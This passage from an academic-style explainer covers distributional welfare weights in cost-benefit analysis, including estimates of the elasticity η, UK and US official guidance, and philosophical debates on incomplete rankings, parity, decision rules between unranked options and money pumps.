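| 0.5 | 1.41 | 85 | −15 |
| 0.74 | 1.67 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 120 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 170 | 70 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 240 | 140 |

The project breaks even when 60 × 2^η = 100, so η = ln(100/60) / ln 2, or about 0.74. It passes for every η from 1 to 2, so officials who disagree about η within that range can all approve it, even though their estimates of the net benefit run from 20 to 140. If one of them thinks that η could be as low as 0.5, the project and doing nothing are unranked, and the government needs some other way to decide.

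Checking the two ends of the range is enough here because the weighted gain rises steadily with η, but it is not always enough. Suppose another project gives 100 to people on median income, takes 120 from people on half the median, and gives 30 to people on a quarter of the median. Its net benefit is 10 when η is 0, −20 when η is 1, and 100 when η is 2, so it passes at both ends of a range from 0 to 2 but fails in the middle. The corner test for sets of weights doesn't apply because the three weights, 1, 2^η and 4^η, follow a curve rather than a straight line as η changes.

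Checking only the ends of the range of η is enough if the effects switch between gains and losses only once when the groups are listed in order of income, because there is then at most one break-even value of η. In the second project, the effects switch twice.

### How economists estimate η

One method starts from income tax. It assumes that the tax schedule imposes the same sacrifice of welfare on every taxpayer, in which case

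η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate).

If someone pays 20 per cent of their income in tax and 30 per cent on the last pound, η is about 1.6. A flat tax, with equal marginal and average rates, would imply an η of 1.

Another method uses choices under risk. Someone who would accept £28,300 for certain in place of an even chance of £20,000 or £40,000 has an η of about 1, and someone who would accept £26,700 has an η of about 2. Economists can also study how households shift their spending between years when interest rates change, study how reported life satisfaction rises with income, or ask experts directly.

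Freeman and Groom bring together the main evidence for the UK and two surveys.

| Evidence | Estimate of η |
|---|---|
| Life satisfaction and income | 1.32 |
| Recent income tax schedule | 1.52 |
| Tax schedules, 1949–2010 | about 1.57 |
| Spending and interest rates | 1.58 |
| Demand for insurance | 2.19 |
| Survey of economists | mean 1.35, median 1 |
| The review's own survey | median 1, or 1.4 among experts |

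Pooling the estimates from behaviour and life satisfaction gives about 1.53, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.44 to 1.61. This interval is too narrow to serve as a range of reasonable values, because pooling them is valid only if all the methods measure the same thing. People buy insurance for reasons that have little to do with what a pound is worth to a stranger, and using their choices to measure welfare raises the same dispute as Harsanyi's theorem. Tax schedules reflect lobbying and the need to raise revenue as well as ideas about fair sacrifice. The life-satisfaction method comes closest to measuring welfare, but it depends on people using the answer scale in comparable ways, and Robbins thought nobody could test that kind of comparison.

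Estimates vary more outside the UK. Those from tax schedules in other countries mostly lie between 1 and 2, those from foreign aid can be below 1, and some experiments on risk and inequality give considerably higher figures. The worked project passes at every figure in the table. Only someone who took the lowest estimates seriously, such as some from foreign aid, would have grounds to leave it unranked.

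Freeman and Groom recommend an elasticity of marginal utility of 1.25, a compromise between the UK evidence and the lower figures that many experts favour. At that value, under Atkinson's leaky-bucket test, a transfer to someone with half the giver's income is worthwhile as long as no more than 58 per cent of it is lost along the way.

### Official guidance

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the current edition of the UK government's guidance on assessing spending proposals, sets η at 1.3. To calculate a group's weight, analysts divide the national median income by the affected group's median income, both adjusted for household size and composition, and raise the result to the power 1.3. Weighting is generally optional, but analysts should estimate the effects on each group's welfare if redistribution is an objective or the distributional effects are highly significant. Anyone who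 presents a weighted result must also present the unweighted one alongside it.

For the worked project, a minister would see a net benefit of −40 without weights and 48 with them. These figures show that the decision depends on the weights, but not how low η would have to be to change it. HM Treasury suggests testing the effect of uncertainty about a group's income, but gives no range for η. It does require analysts to calculate "switching values", the values of key assumptions at which the preferred option would stop being worthwhile. The break-even η of 0.74 is a switching value, so analysts could report it without a change to the guidance.

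HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, as it stood in February 2026, used a different elasticity, 1.0, for comparisons over time. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for comparisons both between people and over time. They accept that inequality between people differs from inequality between generations, but defend the common value as a simplifying convention. They also want a weighted result reported alongside the unweighted one whenever a project has material distributional effects.

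EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026) reports that the Treasury published its response to the discount rate review on 28 October 2026. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and cut the headline discount rate to 3 per cent. Lowering the elasticity of the marginal utility of income from 1.3 to 1.25 would hardly change the distributional weights. The weight at half the median income, for example, would fall from 2.46 to 2.38. Requiring a weighted result would matter more, because many analyses would then include one for the first time.

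The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) introduced weights in 2023, when it revised Circular A-4, its guidance on assessing regulations. The revision used the same formula with an η of 1.4. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) describes the weights as a new option for agencies and examines the modelling and data problems that the revised guidance raises. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024, and OMB rescinded it in February 2025. Agencies returned to the 2003 version, which asks for a separate description of who gains and loses. Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, then revoked the 2023 guidance on federal spending programmes, which contained the same formula, and restored the 1992 text.

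| Source of the value | η | Weight at half the median | Net benefit of the worked project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeman and Groom's recommendation | 1.25 | 2.38 | 43 |
| UK Green Book, 2026 | 1.3 | 2.46 | 48 |
| US Circular A-4, 2023 (revoked) | 1.4 | 2.64 | 58 |

The values are close together, so the dispute in the United States was mainly about whether to use weights at all. The economist Viscusi thinks any Republican administration would probably have revoked the circular, and a centrist Democratic one would probably have done so too because of the weights.

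The German Environment Agency applies weights of this kind to climate damage, much of which falls on countries poorer than Germany. Its 2020 guidance on environmental costs gave two values for a tonne of carbon dioxide, €195 and €680. The values differ because they give different weight to the welfare of future generations, not because they use a range of η.

Development banks considered distributional weights much earlier. The World Bank published a manual that included them in 1975, but its staff rarely used them. Sen, Partha Dasgupta and Stephen Marglin had written a similar guide for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization in 1972. They suggested that if a government would not state its weights, analysts could work out the break-even weight for a project and see what ministers decided.

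### Inferring a government's weights from its decisions

Kaushik Basu examined the theory behind this suggestion in his 1980 book *Revealed Preference of Government*. If a government ranks projects by a weighted sum, each decision limits what its weights can be. Approving the project in the worked example implies a weight of at least 100/60, or 1.67, at half the median income. If the government also rejects a project that costs the same but gives those people only 40, the weight is at most 2.5. Together, the two decisions imply an η between about 0.74 and 1.32.

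With more income groups, each decision puts one linear limit on the weights. The weightings that satisfy every limit form an admissible set, which an analyst can use to compare new projects. A project that costs 100 and gives 65 passes at every weight from 1.67 to 2.5, while one that gives 50 remains unranked until another government decision narrows the range.

The method fails if the decisions contradict each other. If a government approves the project giving 60 and rejects one giving 70 at the same cost, no set of weights fits both decisions. Governments may well do this, because ministers also respond to lobbying, party promises and poor forecasts. An analyst could discard the decisions that seem to have such causes, but would then be choosing the weights indirectly.

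Even when a government's decisions are consistent, the weights inferred from them only reflect what it has favoured in the past. If it has neglected the poor, the inferred weights on their gains will be low, and new projects that help them will fail the cost-benefit test. Inferred weights can reveal inconsistent decisions, but they can't show that a government's priorities are right. Estimating η from the tax schedule has the same limitation, because it also uses a political decision as evidence of social values.

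### Could taxes redistribute more cheaply?

A common objection is that governments should choose the most efficient projects and leave redistribution to taxes and benefits. The project in the worked example delivers 60 to poorer people for every 100 it costs people on median income. If a cash transfer could deliver 75 for the same cost, it would be better than the project at every value of η. A weighted analysis that compares the project only with doing nothing would not show this.

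This is a good reason to include a cash transfer among the options, but not to drop the weights. The transfer is better only if the government would make it. If parliament has refused to raise benefits, the alternative to the project may be doing nothing. Transfers also have costs, since taxes and means-tested benefits can discourage people from earning. If more than 40 of every 100 is lost this way, the project is the cheaper way to help. Regulations that favour people on low incomes can also discourage earning, so a fair comparison counts this cost for both the Regulation and the transfer.

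*Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) social welfare function is not society's social welfare function* warns that using the American weights to decide which property to protect from physical harm could be very inefficient. An agency might protect £100 of property belonging to people on half the median income before £250 belonging to people on the median income, even though the richer group could have paid for its own protection and compensated the poorer group.

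The same article finds that the weights could lead to unequal protection against risks to life. People will pay more for safety as their incomes rise. If their willingness to pay rose by 1.4 per cent for each 1 per cent of income, weights with an η of 1.4 would exactly cancel the difference, and everyone's life would count equally. If it rose only in proportion to income, the life of someone on half the median income would count for about 1.3 times as much as that of someone at the median. The article argues that current evidence does not show that the weights would fully cancel the difference. Officials can avoid the problem by using one value of life for everyone and applying weights only to money.

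### Room for manipulation

Critics also worry that officials will choose the weights to get the result they want. In the worked project, an official could secure approval by setting η at 0.8 or rejection by setting it at 0.7. HM Treasury prevents this by fixing η centrally. Publishing a range would also help, though officials could still argue about whether its lower limit should be 0.7 or 0.8.

Even when η is fixed, analysts must choose how to define the groups. Freeman and Groom simulated an income distribution similar to the UK's, with η at 1.3. If each person had their own weight, the average weight in the poorest fifth would be about 3.2 times that in the middle fifth. The Green Book's method, which gives each group one weight based on its median income, makes the ratio 2.7. This is lower because the very poorest people have extremely high weights, which a median doesn't reflect. But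 if most of a project's benefits went to the better-off members of the poorest fifth, even 2.7 could be too high. An analyst therefore needs to know who within a group will benefit, and publishing the unweighted result doesn't show this.

### Weights that depend on more than income

Some people think the weights should depend on fairness as well as income. In 2016, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed assessing small tax changes with weights that could depend, for example, on how much tax someone already pays. Sher (2021) proves in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* that such weights rank tax policies in cycles unless they have an essentially utilitarian form.

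A simplified example shows how a cycle can arise. Suppose an extra dollar counts for 2 if it goes to someone who pays $20,000 in tax and for 1 if it goes to someone who pays $10,000. Ana pays $20,000 and Ben pays $10,000.

1. Taking a dollar from Ben and giving it to Ana is an improvement.
2. A tax reform then leads Ana to earn less and Ben to earn more, so that she pays about $10,000 and he pays about $20,000. Both are exactly as well off as before the reform, so it is neither better nor worse.
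3. Taking a dollar from Ana and giving it to Ben is now an improvement.
4. Undoing the reform is again neutral, and it brings back the original position.

Two improvements and two neutral changes have led back to the start, so the original position would have to be better than itself.

A defender could reply that the weights are only for judging small changes to the existing policy, so a global ranking is unnecessary. Sher answers that once the weights favour a change, the government will want to assess the new policy too, and a series of such changes can lead back to the original policy. He suggests building fairness into the overall objective instead, but a government might then choose a fairer policy that leaves everyone worse off, which violates the Pareto principle.

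Weights of the form (m / y)^η avoid Sher's result if they measure what an extra pound adds to each person's welfare, because each value of η then corresponds to a single welfare function. But analysts can still contradict themselves if they apply the weights to large changes in income. Suppose Ana has £20,000, Ben has £40,000, and η is 1. Ana's pounds count for twice as much as Ben's, so moving £30,000 from Ben to Ana seems to be an improvement. Ana then has £50,000 and Ben has £10,000. His pounds now count for five times as much as hers, so moving the money back also seems to be an improvement. For changes of this size, analysts should compare total welfare before and after. When η is 1, total welfare is the sum of the logarithms of incomes, which is lower after the transfer to Ana.

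## What an unranked pair means

If a project passes a cost-benefit test when η is 1 and fails when it is 0.5, officials who accept both values leave it unranked against doing nothing. They may be waiting for better estimates of η, or they may have reached a final judgment that neither option is at least as good as the other. The intersection ranking is the same in both cases.

### Tentative and assertive incompleteness

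Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls incompleteness tentative if more information or thought could remove it, and assertive if it is the conclusion of finished reasoning. His example of assertive incompleteness is Ashraf, who opposes terrorism in West Asia. A terrorist group threatens to destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and to kill a thousand people somewhere else. Ashraf can prevent only one attack. After thinking as hard as he can, he may conclude that neither saving the city nor saving the people is at least as good as the other. He can still rank many other pairs. For example, he would rather lose Nineveh than the whole of Syria.

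Sen argues that this judgement answers every question about the pair. "Saving the city is at least as good as saving the people" is false, and so is the reverse. Ashraf would be making a mistake only if one of the two had to be true, and Sen asks why one must be. Replying that a complete ranking would help with decisions begs the question. Someone who loves bananas and hates apples can choose between them without a common unit, so the lack of one for cities and lives isn't the problem either. Readers who are sure that a thousand lives matter more than Nineveh can lower the number until they are no longer sure.

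Tentative incompleteness may arise because a fact is missing or because the problem is too complex to think through in time. Sen accepts the philosopher Isaac Levi's point in *Hard Choices* (1986) that someone who expects to resolve the matter later still has to work out what to do now. Sen proposes choosing a maximal option, one that no available option is ranked strictly above.

### Four readings of a set of weights

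A range of welfare weights can represent at least four different things. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben each have 12 in x, while in y Ana has 18 and Ben has 4. The weighted total is higher in x if Ana's weight relative to Ben's is below 4/3, and higher in y if it is above 4/3, so a range from 1/2 to 2 leaves the pair unranked.

| What the range records | What it means that x and y are unranked | What more evidence about Ana and Ben could do |
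|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of an exact true weight | One is better or they tie, but the observer doesn't know which | Show on which side of 4/3 the true weight lies |
| Disagreement between people | Some people rank x higher and others y | Help if they disagree about facts |
| Vagueness in "better for the group" | It is neither true nor false that x is better | Nothing, once the relevant facts are known |
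| No exact truth about the weights | It is false that either is at least as good as the other | Nothing, once the relevant facts are known |

If the range reflects ignorance, a study can help with this choice only if it might rule out all the weights on one side of 4/3. Narrowing the range to between 1/2 and 1.3 would put x first, but narrowing it to between 1/2 and 1.6 would leave the pair unranked. The incompleteness is tentative even if nobody ever does the study.

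If the range records disagreement, a survey might find that 70 per cent of people put Ana's weight below 4/3, but this would not show that they are right. Bellanca and Biggeri note that, in Sen's approach, one person can choose a range by private reasoning, while a group needs public discussion and democratic acceptance. Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, considers the view that groups can be agents whose evaluations we can assess for rationality. On that view, a divided committee could, like Ashraf, have an incomplete ranking of its own.

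The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse. Piggins and Salles explain the difference with supervaluation, a theory of vague words. A statement is true if it is true under every admissible way of making its words precise, false if it is false under every such way, and otherwise neither. If "old" could mean at least 60 or at least 65, "Jim is old" is neither true nor false when Jim is 64. We can likewise treat each weighting as one way of making "better for the group" precise. Under any single weighting, at least one of x and y is at least as good as the other. Supervaluation therefore makes it true that one of them is at least as good as the other, even when it is not true of x or of y in particular. On Sen's view of Nineveh, that general statement is false. Piggins and Salles find that only a small change would turn the method in Sen's work on inequality into supervaluation.

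One range can also combine several of these readings. Better data might narrow the range from 1/2–2 to 0.8–1.5, and the remaining range might reflect disagreement that no data could remove.

### The small-improvement test

We can test whether two options are tied by making one slightly better. If they were equally good, the improved option must now be better than the other, so if it isn't, they were not tied. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this the small-improvement argument, and Rabinowicz (2007) describes it in *Modeling parity and incomparability*.

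Suppose Ana's welfare in x rises from 12 to 12.5. The weighted difference between x and y becomes 8 − 5.5t, where t is Ana's relative weight. This falls from 5.25 when t is 1/2 to −3 when t is 2, so the pair is still unranked. If 4/3 were the only admissible weight, x would tie with y before the improvement and lead by about 0.67 after it.

The test shows that the observer's ranking doesn't treat x and y as tied, but it can't rule out that they are equally good. Someone who doesn't know the true weight would hesitate to put the improved x above y even if that weight were exactly 4/3. An observer needs some reason to think there is no exact weight to discover before moving from "I cannot rank them" to "neither is at least as good", as Ashraf does.

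### Vagueness

Broome argues in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* that all such cases are cases of vagueness. Sugden (2009) also represents vagueness in *On modelling vagueness* by several eligible rankings, each complete and transitive, and a set of weights has the same structure.

Broome once relied on what he called the collapsing principle, which says that if x is definitely not better than y, but y is not definitely not better than x, then y is definitely better than x. He now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who prefers to take holidays in large countries but has no preference between two large countries or between two that aren't large. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is therefore definitely not better than France, but it is vague whether France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, which would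 require France to be definitely large. *Incommensurability as vagueness* defends the vagueness view without this principle.

Broome's remaining formal argument is that unranked options seem to differ in how close they come to being better. The original x beats y at every weight below 1.33, and the improved x does so at every weight below about 1.45, so on the vagueness view the improved x comes closer to being better than y. If it is simply false that either version is better than y, neither seems to come closer than the other. This argument is weaker against Sen, because someone who denies that there is an exact truth can still point out that a wider range of reasonable weights favours the improved x.

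A second argument concerns a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France, who must either stay with a mother in need or try to join the Free French Forces in Britain. Suppose the student turns down a fairly safe passage to Britain, and the next day accepts a more dangerous one. Neither choice looks wrong on its own, yet the student ends up with a worse option than the one rejected the day before. However we make "better" precise, either the safe passage was better than staying, or staying was better than the dangerous passage. Broome concludes that one of the two choices was definitely wrong, even if there is no answer to which. One of them was also wrong if exact weights exist but are unknown. If Sen's view of Nineveh also fits this case, each choice was permissible when the student made it.

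### Parity and permissible preferences

Chang holds in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that such sequences of choices can be perfectly rational. Someone may choose interior design over banking and later take a banking job without the bonus once on offer. People change direction throughout their lives even when they lose something by it, and she thinks hard choices exist to allow this.

Chang also objects that an arbitrary ruling can settle a vague case but not a hard one. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can settle the matter by deciding to call him bald, but deciding to call banking the better career leaves open whether it is better. Likewise, officials who set Ana's weight at 1 get a ranking of x above y, but a critic can still reasonably ask whether x is better. Some defenders of vagueness reply that the question only seems open because the stakes are high or other people would decide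 differently. Chang answers that such questions stay open even when little is at stake, as when a teacher arbitrarily declares one of two children's finger paintings the more beautiful.

Chang thinks two options can be on a par, which means they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang doubts that there is always an exact but unknown truth about whether one more dollar of salary would make banking the better career.

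The argument that options on a par are comparable starts with an option clearly worse than x and turns it into y through small improvements, each in one respect. If no small improvement can make a comparable option incomparable with x, then y must be comparable with x. Rabinowicz, like Piggins and Salles, points out that this resembles the paradox of the heap, in which adding one grain of sand never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. Chang's objection to arbitrary rulings is therefore stronger than this argument for parity.

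Rabinowicz defines parity precisely without relying on that argument. One option is better than another if rationality requires us to prefer it, and the two are equally good if rationality requires indifference. They are on a par if rationality permits us to prefer either one. They are incomparable if no permissible ranking places one at least as high as the other.

When Sen's construction leaves x and y unranked, some admissible weightings favour x and others favour y. If each admissible weighting represents a permissible preference, every such pair is on a par rather than incomparable. One person can then be right to prefer x and another right to prefer y, and neither needs more evidence.

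Rabinowicz developed this model as an alternative to Joshua Gert's. Gert's model gives each option its own interval of permissible preference strengths and compares the intervals. Two intervals can overlap even when every permissible assignment of strengths ranks the options the same way, as the weighted totals of x and z did in the earlier example.

Rabinowicz allows the student to prefer staying to the safe passage, or the dangerous passage to staying, but not both at once. Because the safe passage is better than the dangerous one, holding both preferences would create a cycle. Broome replies that the student could rationally reconsider overnight and change preferences, so this rule gives little protection against the bad outcome.

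### Tragic dilemmas

Bellanca and Biggeri complain that Sen accommodates incompleteness too easily and leaves out dilemmas. They define a dilemma as a choice in which a person can achieve one value only by losing another and cannot order the options. In one of their examples, the twins Emma and Martha are equally gifted at music, but their mother can afford lessons for only one. Their mother could toss a coin, but that would seem unjust and senseless to her. She wants a reason, partly because the choice will shape who she is.

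By this definition, Ashraf faces a dilemma too, so Sen's later lecture does include such cases. But the complaint is partly fair, because Sen says only that Ashraf can sensibly choose either option and doesn't explain what he would lose by choosing or what the choice would mean to him.

Another of their examples is harder to represent with weights. A Tibetan can publicly accept the Chinese government's rules and gain access to jobs, education and health care, or openly follow the Dalai Lama and lose much of that access. A finite range of weights implies that a large enough gain in jobs, education and health care would make up for any given loss of cultural identity, but someone facing this choice may deny that any gain could.

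### Is the boundary arbitrary?

Replacing an exact weight with a range from 1/2 to 2 raises the question of why the upper limit is 2 and not 2.1. Suppose Ana's welfare in x can vary while everything else in x and y stays the same. With a single weight of 1, x overtakes y when her welfare passes 10. With the range, y ranks above x if her welfare is 2 or less, x ranks above y if it is 14 or more, and the pair is unranked in between. A critic can object that the range replaces one arbitrary threshold with two. If Ana's welfare in x rose from 13.99 to 14, nobody would notice the difference, but x would go from being unranked against y to ranking above it.

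Setting limits on welfare weights does less harm than setting exact weights, where a small error can reverse the ranking of two states. A small error in a limit can only leave unranked a pair that should be ranked, or rank a pair that should be unranked.

An observer can also use a nested series of ranges instead of a single one. In the original example, x ranks above z for every ratio bound up to 4, but above y only for bounds up to 4/3. Reporting both figures shows how much each ranking depends on the bound. Hajek and Rabinowicz similarly use a class of permissible preference orderings to define degrees of commensurability. Before a government acts on a ranking, someone must still decide up to what bound it should hold.

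Another reply is that the limits can be vague. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, adds vagueness to the model of permissible preferences without removing incommensurability. If the upper limit could be anything from 1.8 to 2.2, x is definitely better than y when Ana's welfare in x is at least about 14.4, and it is vague whether x is better when it is between about 13.6 and 14.4. This replaces the sharp boundary at 14 with new boundaries at about 13.6 and 14.4. Broome's view has a similar difficulty, because "x is better" still stops being definitely true at some point.

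Sen would leave the limits to public reasoning. He points out that Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft could firmly agree on abolishing slavery even though Smith would probably have given markets a larger role afterwards. In the same way, people can agree to exclude a weight of 100 for Ana without agreeing on where the reasonable weights end. They may still settle on an upper limit of 2 just because it is a round number, but raising it to 2.1 would change the result for x and y only if Ana's welfare in x were between 14 and about 14.2.

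## Choosing between unranked options

An official who cannot rank two policies may still have to adopt one of them. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben have welfare of 12 and 12 in x, 18 and 4 in y, and 8 and 13 in z. If Ana's relative weight can be anything from 1/2 to 2, x ranks above z, and y cannot be ranked against either.

### Maximal and optimal options

An option is optimal if it ranks at least as high as every other available option, and maximal if no available option ranks strictly above it. None of the three states is optimal, but x and y are maximal. Every optimal option is also maximal, and if the ranking is complete and transitive, every maximal option is optimal. A transitive ranking of finitely many options has at least one maximal option, because someone who keeps moving to a higher-ranked option can never return to an earlier one and must eventually stop.

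Sen argues that it is reasonable to pick any maximal option. He illustrates this with the fable of Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not work out which of two haystacks was better. One haystack probably was better, but either was better than starving. Many people read the fable as being about indifference, but Sen prefers to think that the ass "died for the cause of 'optimal choice'". In his view, reasoning rules out starvation but cannot by itself settle which haystack to choose.

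Most political choices are harder than this. Starving ranks below both haystacks, but in the earlier cost-benefit example, doing nothing is unranked against the project if officials accept both 0.5 and 1 as values of η. Doing nothing is therefore also maximal, and Sen's argument gives the officials no reason to act. Also, if a government picks y over x, Ben gets 4 instead of 12. He can fairly ask why, and "neither was better" is a weak answer.

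### Levi's stricter rule

Levi agrees that a rational choice need not be optimal, but he requires more than maximality. The option must be weight-supported, meaning that it is best under at least one admissible weighting. Both x and y are weight-supported, since x is best when Ana's relative weight is below 4/3 and y is best when it is above. Except for ties at the edge of the range, every weight-supported option is maximal.

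The reverse can fail when there are three or more options. Suppose a group can give Ana and Ben (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4), and Ana's share of the total weight, p, lies between 0.3 and 0.7. An option's regret at a given weighting is the best score at that weighting minus the option's own score.

| Option | Score | At p = 0.3 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.7 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10p | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
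| (0, 10) | 10 − 10p | 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Each option beats each of the others at some weighting, so all three are maximal. But at every weighting either (10, 0) or (0, 10) scores at least 5, so (4, 4) is never best and Levi's rule excludes it. Anyone who chooses (4, 4) knows that at every admissible weighting some other option is better. A defender of that choice can reply that the best option depends on the weighting, so nobody can name the one that the group should have chosen instead.

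This reply fails if the group can toss a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10). The toss has an expected score of 5 under every weighting, so it ranks above (4, 4), which is then no longer maximal. More generally, suppose the list of options is finite and the set of weights is convex and includes its boundary. If an option is not best under any weighting, then some lottery over the other options beats it under every weighting.

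Some people will still prefer (4, 4) because the toss leaves one person with nothing. Weighted sums of welfare cannot reflect this concern, but the group could apply a concave function to each person's welfare before adding. With square roots, (4, 4) is best whenever p is between about 0.37 and 0.63, so (4, 4) passes Levi's test. It is therefore better to address this concern by changing the social welfare functions than by abandoning Levi's rule.

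*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) contrasts maximality, Levi's rule and worst-case choice for someone with a set of probabilities. All three rules reject an option if another has higher expected utility under every probability in the set. The three-option example shows a limitation of pairwise comparison. If we replace (4, 4) with (5.5, 5.5), all three pairs remain unranked, but (5.5, 5.5) is best when p is between 0.45 and 0.55. The intersection ranking is the same with either option, so applying Levi's rule requires the weights themselves.

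Levi's rule can also handle uncertainty about weights and facts together. *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* defines the rule so that an option passes if it maximizes expected utility for at least one pair of an admissible probability function and an admissible utility function.

### What other rules add

Maximality and Levi's rule often leave several options. Any rule that narrows the choice further has to use something besides the range of weights.

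| Rule | Choice in the three-option example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case score | (4, 4) | A common scale for scores under different weightings, and comparable welfare levels |
| Smallest maximum regret | (4, 4) | A common scale, and the influence of other available options |
| Central weights | (10, 0) or (0, 10), which tie | A reason to trust the middle of the range |
| Keep the status quo | Whatever is already in place | History |
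| Fair lottery | An equal chance of (10, 0) or (0, 10) | A view about fair procedure |
| Second criterion, such as helping the worst off | (4, 4) | Another value |
| Vote | Depends on the voters | The number of supporters |
| Further inquiry | None yet | New evidence, at the cost of waiting |

The worst-case and regret rules depend on how we scale the weights. The intersection ranking uses only their ratio, so it would stay the same if we fixed Ben's weight at 1 and let Ana's run from 3/7 to 7/3. The lowest scores would then be about 4.3 for (10, 0), 10 for (0, 10) and 5.7 for (4, 4), and the worst-case rule would choose (0, 10). The largest regrets would be about 5.7, 13.3 and 10, and the regret rule would choose (10, 0). Anyone who uses these rules to defend (4, 4) must therefore explain why the weights should add up to 1.

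Like Danan's complete ranking, the worst-case rule requires comparable levels of welfare. The regret rule does not, because it uses only differences in welfare, but its choice can depend on options it rejects. If (16, −8) becomes available, the largest regret rises to 4.8 for (4, 4) but stays at 4 for (10, 0), so the rule switches from (4, 4) to (10, 0).

Central weights give a complete ranking, but which weights are central depends on how the weights are expressed. If Ana's relative weight runs from 1/2 to 2.5, the midpoint is 1.5, which ranks y above x. Her share of the total weight then runs from 1/3 to 5/7, and the midpoint of that range corresponds to a relative weight of 1.1, which ranks x above y.

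The economist Truman Bewley proposed the status-quo rule for people who judge their options by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Under the rule, they give up their current position only for something better under every probability in the set. A government that applies the rule to welfare weights keeps an existing policy if even one weighting favours it over the reform. This avoids the cost of changes that the government may later reverse, but it protects whoever benefits from past decisions.

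A fair coin toss gives Ana and Ben equal chances. If the group judges lotteries by expected welfare, the toss has a worst-case score of 5 and a maximum regret of 2, so the worst-case and regret rules would both choose it over (4, 4). In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) find that people in experiments deliberately randomize because they are indifferent, want to hedge or have incomplete preferences. A coin toss alone therefore does not show that someone cannot rank the options.

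With a second criterion, the order of the tests matters. If the group looks for the maximal option that is best for the worst-off person, it chooses (4, 4). If it applies Levi's rule first, only (10, 0) and (0, 10) remain, and each gives one person 0.

Using a second criterion to settle unranked pairs one at a time can also produce a cycle. Suppose z is the cheapest state to bring about, followed by y and then x. Cost ranks z above y and y above x, but the weights rank x above z. The group can avoid the cycle by comparing costs only once, among the maximal options x and y, which selects y.

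In a vote, nobody whose weighting lies in the admissible range would put (4, 4) first. The most moderate voters, with p between 0.4 and 0.6, would put this equal split last, while those with more extreme weightings would put it second. When only Ana's and Ben's welfare is at stake and the number of voters is odd, the voter with the median weighting is on the winning side of every pairwise majority vote, so voting is in effect another way of choosing central weights. When more people's welfare is at stake, majority preferences can form a cycle. Although a vote can give a decision democratic authority, the result does not show that the winning weights are right.

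Further inquiry is the only rule in the table that may justify narrowing the range of welfare weights. But if (10, 0) is the current policy, Ben has nothing while the inquiry lasts.

### Money pumps

A series of choices may be unreasonable even if each choice is reasonable. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves someone with less than they could have kept by refusing to trade. People who rank a above b, b above c and c above a are clearly vulnerable, because they would pay a little for each trade around the cycle.

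In 1976, the economist Kotaro Suzumura proposed a condition that rules out such cycles without requiring the ranking to be complete or even transitive. If a chain of "at least as high" judgements leads from a to c, c must not rank strictly above a. For example, a committee that ranks a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, may leave a and c unranked but may not put c above a. Sen (2018), in *The importance of incompleteness*, counts this use of incompleteness among Suzumura's important contributions.

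The intersection ranking is transitive, so it always meets Suzumura's condition. The condition is more useful for a government that builds a ranking one decision at a time and has not worked out everything its decisions imply. If that ranking meets the condition, the government can always extend it to a complete ordering without reversing any earlier judgement.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proves that, when outcomes are certain, people whose preferences meet Suzumura's condition cannot be forced into a sure loss, even if they never look ahead. The proof assumes that they reject any option that ranks below another, and any option that ties with a rejected one.

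But choosing freely between unranked options can still lead to a loss. Let x′ be a state in which Ana and Ben each have 11.5, or 0.5 less than in x. Then x ranks above x′, but y is unranked against both. A group that starts with x may therefore exchange it for y, and then y for x′. Each exchange is between unranked options, but together they leave Ana and Ben worse off. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, grants that this is a poor way to exploit anyone, because the group may stop at y. The objection is that a rational agent would not knowingly end up with x′ when it could have kept x for free.

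One reply is that after exchanging x for y, the group should refuse anything that ranks below x. Gustafsson objects that only the options still available should matter. Under this rule, two groups with the same weights and the same choice between y and x′ could have different obligations because one of them once had x. A new government might have to reject a policy because of an offer its predecessor turned down. This drawback seems minor, because the rule only requires the group to choose y over x′, which its weights already allowed.

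Another reply is that the group can plan ahead. Exchanging x for y might lead to x′, which is worse than x, and cannot lead to anything better than x, so a cautious group would keep x. Gustafsson accepts this solution for the simple case but shows that it fails for a longer series of offers. Suppose a group with x receives up to four offers, one at a time, and accepting any of them ends the series.

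| Offer | State | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x′ | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 2 | x″ | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | y | 18 | 4 |
| 4 | y′ | 17.5 | 3.5 |

The group works backwards from the last offer:

- At offer 4, x and y′ are unranked, so the group might end up with either.
- At offer 3, refusing y might therefore lead to y′, which is worse than y, and cannot lead to anything better than y. A cautious group accepts y.
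- At offer 2, the real choice is between x″ and y, which are unranked, so the group might accept x″.
- At offer 1, refusing x′ might therefore lead to x″, which is worse than x′, and cannot lead to anything better than x′. A cautious group accepts x′.

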